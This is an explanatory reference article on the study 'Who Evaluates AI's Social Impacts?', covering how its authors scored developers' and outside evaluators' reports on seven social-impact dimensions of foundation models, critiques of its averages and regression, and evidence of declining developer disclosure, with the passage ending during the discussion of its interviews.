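# "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?": what developers and outside evaluators report

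## What did the study examine, and how did it score each report?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines what AI developers and outside evaluators publish about the social effects of AI models. Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh, Jenny Chim and more than thirty co-authors posted the first version in November 2025. A revised version, with some changed numbers, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 and supersedes the first. A co-author, Gohar (2026), announced its acceptance that May in *Social Impacts Icml*. The authors gathered the launch documents of 186 models and 248 later sources, scored how specifically each one reports on seven kinds of social impact, and interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

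The study concerns foundation models, which are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, that generate text, images or other content. A developer that releases one usually publishes a model card, which describes the model and its test results, or a system card, which does the same for the whole product around the model.

People rely on these documents largely because they have little else. When a model launches, outsiders have had little or no time to use it, and the developer may never disclose some relevant facts, such as the electricity bill for training. According to the lay summary of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, the public, regulators and companies usually judge whether a model suits a purpose by the test results its developer publishes. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients will probably start with the model card. If the card doesn't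 cover how well the model writes Spanish, or whether it repeats personal data from its training text, the hospital must run its own tests or decide without that information.

The study's central distinction is between first-party reports, which are evaluations published by the model's developer, and third-party evaluations, which come from anyone else, such as a university group, a nonprofit or the operator of a leaderboard (a web page that ranks models by test score). Outsiders can ask a model questions and count the bad answers, and they have no product to protect. But they generally can't find out how many people labeled the training data, or what those people earned, unless the developer tells them.

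The Foundation Model Transparency Index and similar projects had already graded how openly developers document their models in general. According to "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?", nobody had yet comprehensively counted what developers and outside evaluators each report about social impacts.

### The coalition and its framework

The authors did this work as part of EvalEval (short for "evaluating evaluations"), a coalition hosted by Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing models and datasets; the University of Edinburgh; and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains language models. EvalEval lists three working groups, for research, infrastructure and organization. The current coalition grew out of a December 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The workshop's announcement, EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024), said that NeurIPS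 had gotten researchers used to writing about the negative effects of their work, but that there was no standard way to assess those effects. Afterwards, in EvalEval's *Next Steps*, the organizers announced a "Broader Impact Coalition" with plans for open-source evaluations, papers and another event. In June 2026 EvalEval released a common format and repository for test results, *Every Eval Ever* (2026). In July it held a workshop in San Diego whose program included a joint effort to build a standardized database of such results, according to MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations* (2026).

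The list of social impacts predates the coalition in its present form and comes from *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023). They convened thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government for two workshops, one to define the categories and one to discuss whether evaluating them was feasible. A session at a 2023 conference on fairness in computing brought in thirty more researchers, and a year of literature reviews followed. At least seven people, including Solaiman, Talat and Ghosh, co-wrote both that paper and the later study, and EvalEval calls the earlier paper "our original framework".

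The framework has two halves. One covers what an evaluator can examine in a base system, meaning a model and its components with no particular use in view. It has seven categories, which the study adopts as its seven dimensions:

- Bias, stereotypes and representational harm: whether the model attaches demeaning or stereotyped associations to groups of people. A report might give the share of sentences about nurses in which the model assumes a woman.
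- Cultural values and sensitive content: hate speech, threats, violent or sexual material, and judgments that differ from one culture to another. A report might state how often a toxicity classifier flags the model's answers.
- Disparate performance: whether the model works less well for some groups than for others. A report might compare accuracy on the same exam questions in English and in Yoruba.
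- Environmental costs and carbon emissions: a report might estimate the tonnes of carbon dioxide from the training run.
- Privacy and data protection: a report might measure how often the model reproduces phone numbers or whole passages from its training data.
- Financial costs: a report might put a dollar figure on the computing time for training.
- Data and content moderation labor: the work of people who label training data and screen a model's output. A report might give their number, countries, pay and access to psychological support.

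The framework separates bias from disparate performance, although the two overlap in ordinary speech. A model that never says anything insulting about Yoruba speakers can still answer their questions badly. The labor dimension covers the workers behind the model, who often do piecework for outside contractors and may spend their days looking at graphic material. It does not cover jobs that AI might displace. Labor, and largely environmental and financial cost too, can't be measured by testing the finished model. Reporting on them means disclosing facts about how the developer made it, so the study counts these disclosures as evaluations.

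The other half of the framework covers people and society under five headings: trust and personal autonomy; inequality and violence against marginalized groups; the concentration of power; work and creative life; and the wider environment. The study leaves out all five. Whether students come to rely too heavily on a chatbot depends on which schools adopt it and how teachers use it, and a developer writing a model card before launch knows neither. Solaiman and colleagues likewise observe that these effects depend heavily on deployment and that fewer general evaluations exist for them. Base-level evaluations, by contrast, can apply to every model in the same way, and a bias in a model's parameters may carry over into any product built on it.

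However, this choice leaves out much of what the public means by the social impact of AI, including unemployment, surveillance and the loss of trust in news. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that evaluations without context give only narrow insight even into the seven things they address.

### Collecting the sources

The study began with a list of pre-trained generative models, both text-only and multimodal, including versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. It excluded models adapted to a particular use. It counted Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 as two releases because each had its own launch material, but counted the different sizes of Meta's Llama 3 as one. The list contains 186 releases from 54 developers, dating from spring 2018 to summer 2025. OpenAI has the most, with 17, followed by Google with 15. About half of the developers have only one.

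For each release, the team manually searched the developer's own sites and combined the material published at launch (a technical report, a model card, a web page) into a single release-time report. If the developer had since revised a document, the team read the newest version. A developer could therefore get credit for information it added to its model card months after launch, so the "release-time" label is not strictly accurate.

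The authors searched for later material in two ways. For research papers, they used Paperfinder, a literature search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. They entered phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a keyword for each dimension, including "stereotype" for bias, "carbon" or "energy" for environmental impact, and "moderation" or "labor" for the workers. They limited the results to peer-reviewed papers from 2024 onward, then added some that team members knew of. Peer-reviewed papers nearly always explain their methods, so restricting the search to them favored sources that would score well on a scale of detail.

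To find leaderboards, the researchers used the same keywords to search Google and the section of Hugging Face's site where users post small applications. They also collected leaderboards from Weval, a platform for publishing evaluations, and screened the results by hand.

The last step was to merge duplicates. If a research group had presented the same experiments in a paper, on a web page and in a leaderboard, the authors treated the three as one source. If a report stated that it used exactly the same data as an earlier document, they scored the two together. They concede that they may have missed some duplicates because of vague reporting, which would make the number of evaluations somewhat too high.

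This yielded 248 post-release sources. The abstract of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* describes them all as third-party, but only 211 come wholly from outsiders. Another 17 come from developers writing about their own models, and 20 contain both kinds of result. Developers can publish results long after a release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. The abstract's error should not distort the comparison between the two groups, because the dataset labels each score as first-party or third-party.

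The study excludes evaluations that developers carry out jointly with outside organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, or METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The paper's reason is that these evaluations cover risks outside the seven dimensions. A developer could therefore work closely with outside testers without that work counting in the study.

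### The detail score

Every score in the dataset is a whole number from 0 to 3, given to one source for one model on one dimension. The authors used a modified version of this scale for environmental and financial cost, since developers rarely report these as benchmark results.

| Score | Five of the dimensions | Environmental and financial cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention, or only generic remarks | No reporting |
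| 1 | A vague statement that the developer checks for a problem, or that the model may have it | The same, or technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost |
| 2 | Concrete results or methods, with too little about how the test worked | A concrete figure for a substantial part of development or hosting, with no clear derivation |
| 3 | Enough about data, metric and design to understand or repeat the test, along with its limitations | A concrete figure with its context and derivation |

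Suppose a developer releases a model called Larch, and its model card has a section on bias. If the section says only that the company believes in fair and inclusive technology, it scores 0. "We checked Larch for social bias before release" scores 1, because it mentions an evaluation but gives no details. "Larch chose the stereotyped answer to 12% of the questions in a public bias benchmark" scores 2, because it gives a result, but readers still don't know which questions the developer asked, how it worded them or which groups they concerned. To score 3, the card would have to name the benchmark and its version, describe the prompts and scoring, break down the 12% by group, and acknowledge limitations, such as that all the questions were in English and drew on American stereotypes.

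The 12% figure does not affect the card's scores, which would have been the same if Larch had chosen the stereotyped answer 60% of the time.

For emissions, a statement in the model card that Larch trained on 1,000 chips for 30 days would score a 1, since a knowledgeable reader could work out a rough figure from it. A bare statement that training emitted 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide would score a 2. The developer would get a 3 for showing the calculation: 1,000 chips drawing 0.7 kilowatts each for 720 hours use 504,000 kilowatt-hours, which at 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour produces about 200 tonnes. For financial costs, an outsider's estimate of what it costs to complete a given task counts, but the prices a developer charges its customers do not, because the authors think they reflect product strategy more than the cost of the system.

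Under these rules, a developer that admits it ran no bias test scores 0, the same as one that doesn't mention bias testing. This seems a little harsh on candid developers, but it didn't affect any scores because the study found no such admission.

A more serious limitation is that the scale measures how fully a source describes a test, not whether the test is sound. A poor test gets a 3 if it is fully described. For example, many evaluations of sensitive content run a model's output through an automatic toxicity scorer. Solaiman and colleagues point out that such tools tend to flag harmless text that mentions an identity group and to miss hostile remarks in coded language. They also criticize testing a multilingual system only in English. Neither fault would lower a source's score if the source explained what it had done. Detail is still worth measuring, because nobody can discover such faults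 without it. But an average of 2.5 on some dimension would not mean that anyone understands that dimension well.

The study also recorded the two groups of sources differently. Each release-time report received a score on all seven dimensions, including zeros, for a total of 1,302 scores. A later source appears only under the dimensions it covers, and a paper that compares ten models appears ten times. Omitting a dimension such as privacy therefore lowers a developer's average at launch but does not count against an outside researcher.

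### How far the annotators agreed

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research assigned the scores, and the team made spot checks by hand. Deciding between a 1 and a 2 takes some judgment, so two people independently scored a sample of 390 items. This included 140 items from scoring 20 releases on all seven dimensions, and 250 picked at random from the post-release sources. They gave the same score to 333 items (85.4%) and came within one point of each other on 375. On two items, their scores were as far apart as the scale allows.

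Raw agreement can flatter a dataset with many zeros in it. On labor, 171 of the 186 release-time reports scored 0. Two annotators who handed out zeros at that rate without reading a word would both write down 0 about 84% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred, D_o, with the disagreement one would expect if chance alone had matched the scores to the items, D_e:

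α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The authors used the version for ranked categories, which treats a 0 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. Alpha was 0.75 for the release-time reports and 0.83 for the post-release sources. By a common rule of thumb, values of 0.8 or above count as reliable, while values between about 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The scores for developers' release-time reports, on which the study's criticism of developers mostly rests, are therefore somewhat less reliable than the post-release scores. Two people scored only 140 of the 1,302 release-time items, so most of those scores also depend on one person's reading.

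Some annotators may have been stricter than others, so the study added two terms to its statistical model of the scores, one for the annotator and one for the item. In five of the seven dimensions, differences between items accounted for much more of the variation than differences between annotators. The gap was especially wide for sensitive content, where the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators. Some documents appear to be hard to classify whoever reads them, and another team would probably have had trouble with many of the same ones.

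### The authors' own stake

The authors disclose that some of them contributed to models or evaluations in the sample, but say they applied the same procedure to every source. Two of the coalition's three hosts, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, are also developers in the study, with five and four releases respectively. The organizers EvalEval lists include four people from Hugging Face and two from EleutherAI.

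If this led to favoritism, it does not show in the averages. Hugging Face's launch documents average 0.43 out of 3 and EleutherAI's 0.61, compared with 1.18 for Meta's. Low scores for the researchers' own side don't rule out a subtler bias in the choice of dimensions or in the decision to grade detail, which suits people who write research papers. The code and full set of scores are public, so anyone who doubts a score can regrade the document.

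## How much do developers report, compared with outside evaluators?

Developers' launch reports leave out most of the seven social impacts. Of the 1,302 scores in the dataset for these reports, 873 are zeros. Sensitive content is the only dimension that as many as half of the reports mention:

| Dimension | Share of the 186 launch reports that say anything about it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% |
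| Financial cost | 46% |
| Environmental cost | 41% |
| Disparate performance | 35% |
| Bias | 33% |
| Privacy | 17% |
| Labor | 8% |

Companies rarely disclose what a model cost to build, but the figure for financial cost is high because stating the hardware and training time is enough to score 1 on both cost dimensions. A higher score requires an actual cost figure. The reports that cover financial cost average about 1.16 out of 3, so at most about 14 of them can have scored above 1.

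Developers have less excuse for the low figures on bias and privacy, because they can test for both on the finished model. Five out of six launch reports give no information about whether the model repeats personal data from its training text.

### Differences between developers

The averages for individual developers vary widely:

| Developer | Releases | Average score at launch (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
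| Google | 15 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (France) | 11 | 0.32 |
| xAI (maker of Grok) | 3 | 0.00 |

Even Google's average is not far above the score for a vague mention. About ten of the 54 developers, including xAI, scored zero on everything, though most of them have only one release in the sample.

These averages give all seven dimensions equal weight, but some developers score much higher on one than on the rest. Meta averages 2.75 on environmental cost, close to the maximum, and zero on labor. Anthropic averages 1.33 on sensitive content and 1.22 on bias, but all nine of its launch reports scored zero on environmental cost. The gap between Meta and Anthropic is therefore far larger on environmental cost than the table shows, and small on bias, where Meta averages 1.50.

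### The headline comparison

The best-known result of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* is that first-party entries average 0.77 out of 3, while third-party entries average 2.64, where an entry is a single score in the dataset. This could suggest that outside evaluators describe their evaluations more than three times as fully as developers do.

However, the two averages are not comparable, because launch reports get a zero for every dimension they omit. Outside sources do not, so they hardly ever score zero.

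Suppose a document scores 3 for its description of a bias test and 2 for its description of a toxicity test, and covers nothing else. If a developer publishes it at launch, it adds seven entries to the dataset, five of them zeros, with an average of 0.71. If a university group publishes the same text, it adds only the 3 and the 2, with an average of 2.5.

The figures in the next three paragraphs, which show how much this matters, are this reference's own calculations from the published tables.

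The 1,302 launch entries have a mean of about 0.56. This is lower than the headline figure of 0.77 because that figure also includes evaluations that developers published later. Without the 873 zeros, the remaining 429 entries have a mean of about 1.7. The gap between launch reports and outside evaluations is about 2.1 points with the zeros and 0.9 without them. More than half of the gap therefore comes from developers reporting nothing, and the rest comes from how much detail they give. When developers do mention a social impact at launch, they typically give a vague statement or a result without much explanation, whereas most outside sources explain their methods.

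Developers' later publications support this reading. "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" counts 191 such entries, scored like outside work, only on the dimensions they cover. To raise the first-party average from 0.56 to 0.77, these entries must average about 2, which is much closer to the outsiders' 2.64 than to the launch reports' 0.56, even though the same companies wrote them. Some of the improvement is probably real, since a research paper on fairness has more room for methods than a model card does, and the study also finds the later reports more comprehensive. But part of it arises because these entries don't receive zeros for the dimensions they leave out.

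The gap in detail nearly disappears for financial cost. Developers who report it average about 1.16 for detail, and third parties about 1.0. Outsiders usually can't see a developer's bills and have to estimate them.

Even the 0.9-point gap may somewhat overstate the difference in how carefully the two groups write. More than a third of the developers' 429 non-zero entries are in the two cost dimensions, where a line about hardware scores only a 1. Outsiders' entries are mostly about the model's behavior, where a standard benchmark and a methods section can score a 3. The team also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from its literature search, which may have raised outsiders' scores.

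It is still reasonable to count the zeros. For someone choosing a model on launch day, a report that omits privacy is no more useful on privacy than no report, so 0.56 is a fair summary of what that person gets. The figure is misleading only when compared with an average for outside evaluators that excludes their omissions.

EvalEval's later project, Evaluation Cards, is a public record of published test results. It handles gaps differently, leaving a cell empty if the developer did not publish a result. The organizers do not estimate or infer a value, so readers can see separately how much is missing and how good the rest is.

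### What the regression adds

"Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" also compares the two groups with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Outside evaluators don't choose models at random. If they mostly study a few large American companies, for example, a simple average could confuse the effect of who wrote the report with the effect of whose model it was about.

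Their regression is ordinal, meaning that it uses only the order of the scores and does not assume that the step from 0 to 1 is as big as the step from 2 to 3. It supposes that behind each score lies an unobserved quantity, η, which can be thought of as a tendency toward detailed reporting. Three cutpoints, c₀, c₁ and c₂, divide the range of η into regions for the four possible scores. In its standard form, the model gives the probability of a score of m or lower as

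Pr(score ≤ m) = F(c_m − η), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the standard form, the expression in brackets is c_m − η, so low scores become less likely as η goes up. The paper prints it as η − c_m, which would make low scores more likely. This appears to be a slip, since the authors interpret all their results according to the standard form.

The value of η is a sum that includes terms for the region, country and developer of the model, and a curve for the year. Other terms depend on whether the model's parameters are public, what sort of organization built it, and whether the report is first-party. The regression can therefore compare what OpenAI publishes about its own models with what others publish about them. It estimates these effects separately for each dimension.

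For bias, the coefficient for first-party reports is −3.64. Other things being equal, the odds of getting a higher score rather than a lower one are therefore about 38 times lower for a developer's report than for an outside report (e^3.64 ≈ 38). The probabilities differ by a smaller factor. If an outside evaluation had a 91% chance of scoring 3 (odds of 10 to 1), a comparable first-party report would have about a 21% chance (odds of 10 to 38).

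The coefficients are strongly negative on six of the dimensions, from −2.22 to −4.67. They barely weaken under more cautious starting assumptions about the size of the effects, or when the effects can differ between developers.

But the regression includes the same zeros as the simple averages, and adjusting for country or company doesn't remove them. For example, the coefficient of −2.22 for financial cost implies odds about nine times lower for developers, although developers who report on cost give slightly more detail than outsiders. The lower odds come from the developers who don't mention cost at all.

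A two-stage model would have been more informative. It could have estimated first whether a launch report covers a dimension, and then how much detail it gives if it does. Only the second stage could fairly include outside sources, because the dataset doesn't record what outsiders chose to ignore.

"Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" states that the gap persists across all seven dimensions, but its estimates don't support this for labor. In the version of the model where effects can differ between developers, the labor coefficient is −0.04, with a 95% interval from −3.36 to 2.52. That interval is compatible with a huge gap in either direction because the dataset has no third-party entries on labor. Another check, which adds terms for the annotators, puts the probability of a negative labor coefficient at 98%, but without any outside scores, that confidence can only come from the model's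 assumptions.

### What outsiders choose to evaluate

Outside evaluators also leave gaps. About half of the roughly 2,700 third-party entries concern sensitive content, which is also the dimension that developers cover most. Outside evaluators add nothing on labor, the dimension that launch reports are most likely to omit.

The search may have exaggerated this pattern. The team used five keywords for sensitive content, including the broad terms "harm" and "culture", but only three for disparate performance: "disparate", "fairness" and "equity". The search could easily have missed a paper that compares a model's accuracy in twenty languages but never describes the differences as unfair. Researchers do study data workers, and the team cites some of this work, but labor entries are absent partly because a study of a contractor or a whole industry doesn't produce a score for a particular model.

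The number of entries also makes outside evaluation look more extensive than it is. There are 231 sources with third-party results, and each supplies about twelve entries on average. A leaderboard that runs one toxicity test on forty models supplies forty entries. All forty will probably get the same score for detail, since one web page explains the test. The leaderboard then has as much weight in an average over entries as forty papers that each test one model. The regression also has no term for the source, so it treats the forty entries as more independent than they are, and its estimates are probably less certain than the published intervals suggest.

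American models receive the most outside evaluations, especially GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Chinese models come next, led by Alibaba's Qwen series. "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" suggests that popularity is the main reason, though it notes that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get. Testing the most widely used models makes sense, but it means that a school or small company that picks a lesser-known model will often have a thin launch report and little outside work to fill the gaps. The total of 2,700 entries doesn't show how common this is. That would require a count of how many of the 186 models have at least one outside evaluation on each dimension.

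Two newer counts, which cover AI evaluations more broadly, show that outsiders produce most of the results in the public record, while developers run most of the tests they cite in their own documents, which a customer is likely to read first. The records described in Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer* include 134,652 results, each for a particular model, benchmark and metric, and 92% of them are third-party. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

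*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also found that the same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' documents, and that developers sometimes fund organizations that help evaluate their models. Evaluations labeled "third-party" in the social impact study may therefore not be independent.

### Openness and type of organization

The regression also shows smaller differences between kinds of models. Reporting on financial cost tends to be more detailed for models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The coefficient is 0.67, which means the odds of a higher score roughly double. The estimate for environmental cost is similar, at 0.61, with a 96% probability that the true effect is positive. Openness makes no clear difference on the other five dimensions, which include bias and privacy.

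Reporting on environmental cost is more detailed for models from universities and nonprofits than for models from companies. The coefficients are 1.35 for academia and 1.45 for nonprofits, so the odds of a higher score are about four times those for company models. (The main text gives 1.53 for academia, a figure left over from the first version of the paper.) Weaker evidence suggests that reporting on disparate performance is better for academic models than for company models, and worse for nonprofit models. Models from government-affiliated organizations do not differ clearly from company models on any dimension.

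These differences reflect what anyone reports about academic or nonprofit models, although "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" describes them as differences in what the developers report. Each model keeps the same label whoever evaluates it, and most entries in the dataset come from outsiders. The coefficient for academia therefore includes evaluations of academic models by people with no connection to the university. The same applies to openness. If open models have better figures on energy use, it may be partly because outsiders can run them on their own machines and measure the energy used.

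Only 8 of the 186 releases come from academic developers and 12 from nonprofits, so a couple of unusually thorough reports could have a large effect on the estimates. Under more cautious starting assumptions, the academic coefficient for environmental cost fell to 0.74, with an interval that just includes zero. The nonprofit coefficient fell to 1.03 but stayed clearly positive. The link between openness and financial cost held up in both alternative versions of the analysis, so it is one of the sturdier secondary findings.

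## Has developers' reporting declined?

According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, developers' launch reports have become less informative over time, most of all on environmental cost and bias. The paper gives average scores for each quarter from 2018 to 2025. Weighting each quarter by its number of releases produces the yearly averages below, which the paper does not print:

| Dimension | 2022 (17 releases) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | First three quarters of 2025 (47) |
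|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Disparate performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Labor | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The overall average for developers' reporting halved between 2022 and 2025, and reporting on environmental cost alone accounts for about half of that drop. Reporting on privacy did not decline, but it was already very low.

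The timing of the decline is less clear than the paper suggests. Environmental reporting averaged 0.63 in the first three quarters of 2023 and 0.62 over the next five, although the paper says it fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The large drops came between 2022 and 2023 and at the start of 2025, when the quarterly average went from 0.79 to 0.21. Reporting was also unusually good in 2022, so a comparison that starts then makes the decline look steeper. The ten releases before 2022 averaged 1.2 on environmental cost.

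Scores for bias reporting stayed at around 0.9 until the middle of 2024, then averaged only 0.36 over the next four quarters. In the third quarter of 2025 the average jumped to 1.09, the highest figure since early 2023. Without that quarter, the 2025 average would be 0.42 instead of 0.57. It is too early to call this a recovery, because the quarter contains only 11 releases. They earned 12 points for bias in total, and three thorough reports could have supplied nine of those. Scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose that quarter. The score for environmental cost did not rise, and the 11 reports earned only 2 points for it in total.

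The scoring procedure may exaggerate the decline a little. The team read the newest version of each document, so a developer had about three years to add a bias section to a 2022 model card, but only weeks or months to add one to a card from summer 2025.

### The changing mix of developers

A yearly average can fall even if no developer reports less. Suppose one careful developer always scores 3 on environmental cost and newcomers always score 0. In the first year, the careful developer launches two models and a newcomer launches one, so the average is 2. In the second year, the careful developer launches two models and newcomers launch four, so the average drops to 1.

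The mix of developers probably changed as the number of releases in the sample rose from 17 in 2022 to 74 in 2024. On environmental cost, launch reports from American developers average 0.84 and those from Chinese developers 0.23. Chinese developers probably account for more of the later releases than of the earlier ones, which would tend to lower the yearly average. CompVis and Runway, two of the groups behind the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion, both averaged the maximum score of 3 on environmental cost. Meta accounts for 8 of the 186 releases, or 4%, but earned 22 of the 122 points that all launch reports received on this dimension, so the yearly average also depends a good deal on how many models Meta launched that year.

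The typical launch report contained less in 2025 than in 2022, so someone choosing a model had less to go on, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for explaining the decline, because established companies that stop publishing something could reverse that decision, whereas newcomers may never have collected the information.

The study's regression does not settle whether developers' reporting has declined. It has terms for both the developer and the year, but it fits a single curve for the year to all evaluations, most of which come from outsiders. That curve shows detail spiking in 2024, although the average for launch reports was slightly lower that year than in 2023. A separate curve for first-party reports would have tested the claimed decline directly, as would a simpler comparison of only the developers that launched models in both 2022 and 2025.

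### Meta and Google

Following each developer separately removes most of this problem. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* charts sixteen developers individually over time and names Meta, Google and Anthropic as examples of declining reporting.

Meta's reporting on bias shows the clearest decline. Its launch reports for OPT (2022), Llama 1 and Llama 2 (both 2023) each scored 3 on bias, while its later releases scored 0 or 1. This is consistent with the published average of 1.5 over eight releases, which totals 12 points, nine from the first three releases and three from the other five. In its most recent release in the sample, Meta mentioned bias only vaguely. Because these scores all come from one developer, a change in the mix of developers can't explain the decline.

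Meta's reporting on environmental cost, however, hardly changed. Its eight reports averaged 2.75, so at least six scored 3, and it kept up that standard for nearly every release through Llama 4 in 2025. Since Meta is also the clearest example of the decline in reporting on bias, a general loss of interest in documentation would be a poor explanation for that decline. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

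Anthropic's decline can't involve environmental cost either, since its launch reports never covered it.

The trend in Google's reporting is harder to interpret because Google has two product lines. Its Gemma models have open weights, while its Gemini models are available only through Google's own services. Google mostly disclosed more about environmental impact in its Gemma reports than in its Gemini reports, which fits the regression's result for open models. Its average for a given year therefore depends on how many models of each kind it launched, and comparing a recent Gemini report with an older Gemma report would show a decline even if Google's reporting practices hadn't changed. A fair test compares each model only with earlier models from the same line.

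The evidence supports a real decline in Meta's reporting on bias. Average reporting on environmental impact has clearly fallen, but it is uncertain how much of that fall comes from developers reporting less than they used to. For developers with only one release in the sample, it is impossible to tell whether reporting got worse.

### Results that arrive after launch

Launch scores exclude anything a developer publishes later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* notes that environmental information about Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared roughly six to eighteen months after those models launched. Mistral's average of zero for environmental cost is accurate for its reporting at launch, but it leaves out the information published later.

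Another possible explanation for the trend is that companies now put their environmental figures in separate papers instead of model cards, which would lower launch scores without changing the total amount disclosed. The study can't rule this out, and it describes its observations on late reporting as preliminary because it has so few cases. Adding the late results to the yearly averages would not solve the problem, because older models have had more time to accumulate them. The search ended in October 2025, so it could not have found a report published a year after a September 2025 launch.

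"Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" argues that late results are still valuable but less helpful. By the time they appear, many people may already be using the model, and it is too late to use the results to choose a different one. Readers also have to find the results, which may be scattered over several documents published at different times. The paper suggests that developers use a standard format that they keep up to date.

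The argument is strongest for customers choosing between models. Google launched Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and half a year later its flagship was Gemini 2.5. A customer who then learned how much energy Gemini 2.0 used would have had to guess whether the newer model was similar. Late figures are more useful to researchers estimating the industry's total emissions and to regulators deciding what to require of future models, because neither group has to make a decision at launch.

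### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a separate project, also recorded a decline. The average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the average of 37 in 2023, the index's first year.

The index grades companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. A company earns a point by disclosing a particular fact about its flagship model or its own practices. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, computing power and labor, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two members of the team score each indicator independently, and the company can then respond. In 2025 these exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average, partly because companies clarified or added to what they had disclosed.

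Only a few of the indicators closely match the study's seven dimensions. Three cover the energy, carbon emissions and water used in the final training run. One covers where data workers are, what they earn and what protections they have, and another covers what the model cost to build. The 2025 edition has no indicator specifically for bias. It gives a point for evaluating the model's risks in general and publishing the results, so a company could probably stop reporting on bias and keep that point if it still published tests for other risks. Many of the remaining indicators have little to do with social impact as the study defines it. For example, Meta earned a point for how it notifies users that it trains on data from its products, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index. That would probably not count as a privacy evaluation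 in the study.

The earlier score of 58 and the later score of 40 also aren't directly comparable, because the team rewrote most of the index. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Several became stricter. For example, companies used to get a point for any clear description of several things their model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". They now have to list the abilities they specifically trained for in the later stages of development. One change made the index more lenient. A company that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data center, can now earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that has it.

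The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were scored for the first time, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14 points each. But low-scoring additions don't explain the whole decline. Judging by the range of scores that Wan and colleagues report, removing all four companies would raise the 2025 average to at most 50, still eight points below the 2024 average.

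A third difference is how the team got its information. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, which often contained previously unpublished facts. In 2025 only 7 did, and the team researched the other 6 itself. This may explain part of the steepest fall, 37 points at Mistral, which did not submit a report in 2025. It can't explain the falls at Meta (29 points) and OpenAI (14), which submitted reports in both years, but stricter indicators may have contributed to those. Google lost 6 points, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, and changes that small could easily come from the new indicators.

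The index's best evidence of a decline in reporting comes from the Israeli company AI21 Labs and doesn't depend on the index's scoring rules. In 2024 the company disclosed the computing power used to train its flagship model, an energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, and an estimate of the resulting emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new flagship, even though it was still one of the three highest-scoring companies. The social impact study found the same kind of change at Meta, except that AI21's missing information was environmental.

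The index also shows that a late disclosure about one model doesn't necessarily lead to better reporting on the next. Mistral eventually published environmental information about Mistral Large, but for its 2025 flagship, Mistral Medium 3, it scored zero on all 34 indicators about resources, including energy, carbon and water.

Neither project covers models launched since the autumn of 2025. A more recent review by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, covers what providers publish after launch. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review used more than 150 documents to track 13 providers on four practices, including sharing data on how people use the models, supporting research on their effects on society, and reporting incidents. A few providers were ahead and the others were moving slowly. These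 practices mostly concern effects that depend on how people use a model. The social impact study left out those effects, so the review can't show whether the rise in bias reporting in the third quarter of 2025 lasted.

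## Why do developers leave social impacts out, and what could change that?

Scores don't show why developers leave so much out, so *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also draws on interviews with ten people, held in September and October 2025 and lasting 45 to 90 minutes each. The paper's main text calls them representatives of model developers, but its appendix lists five people from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society group. Seven were in the United States, and the others were in France, Canada and Britain.

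The authors recruited the interviewees through their own professional contacts and those contacts' suggestions. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show charts of the results first and then ask why the trends were occurring. This invited interviewees to explain a decline that some might otherwise have questioned. One author chose the published quotations.

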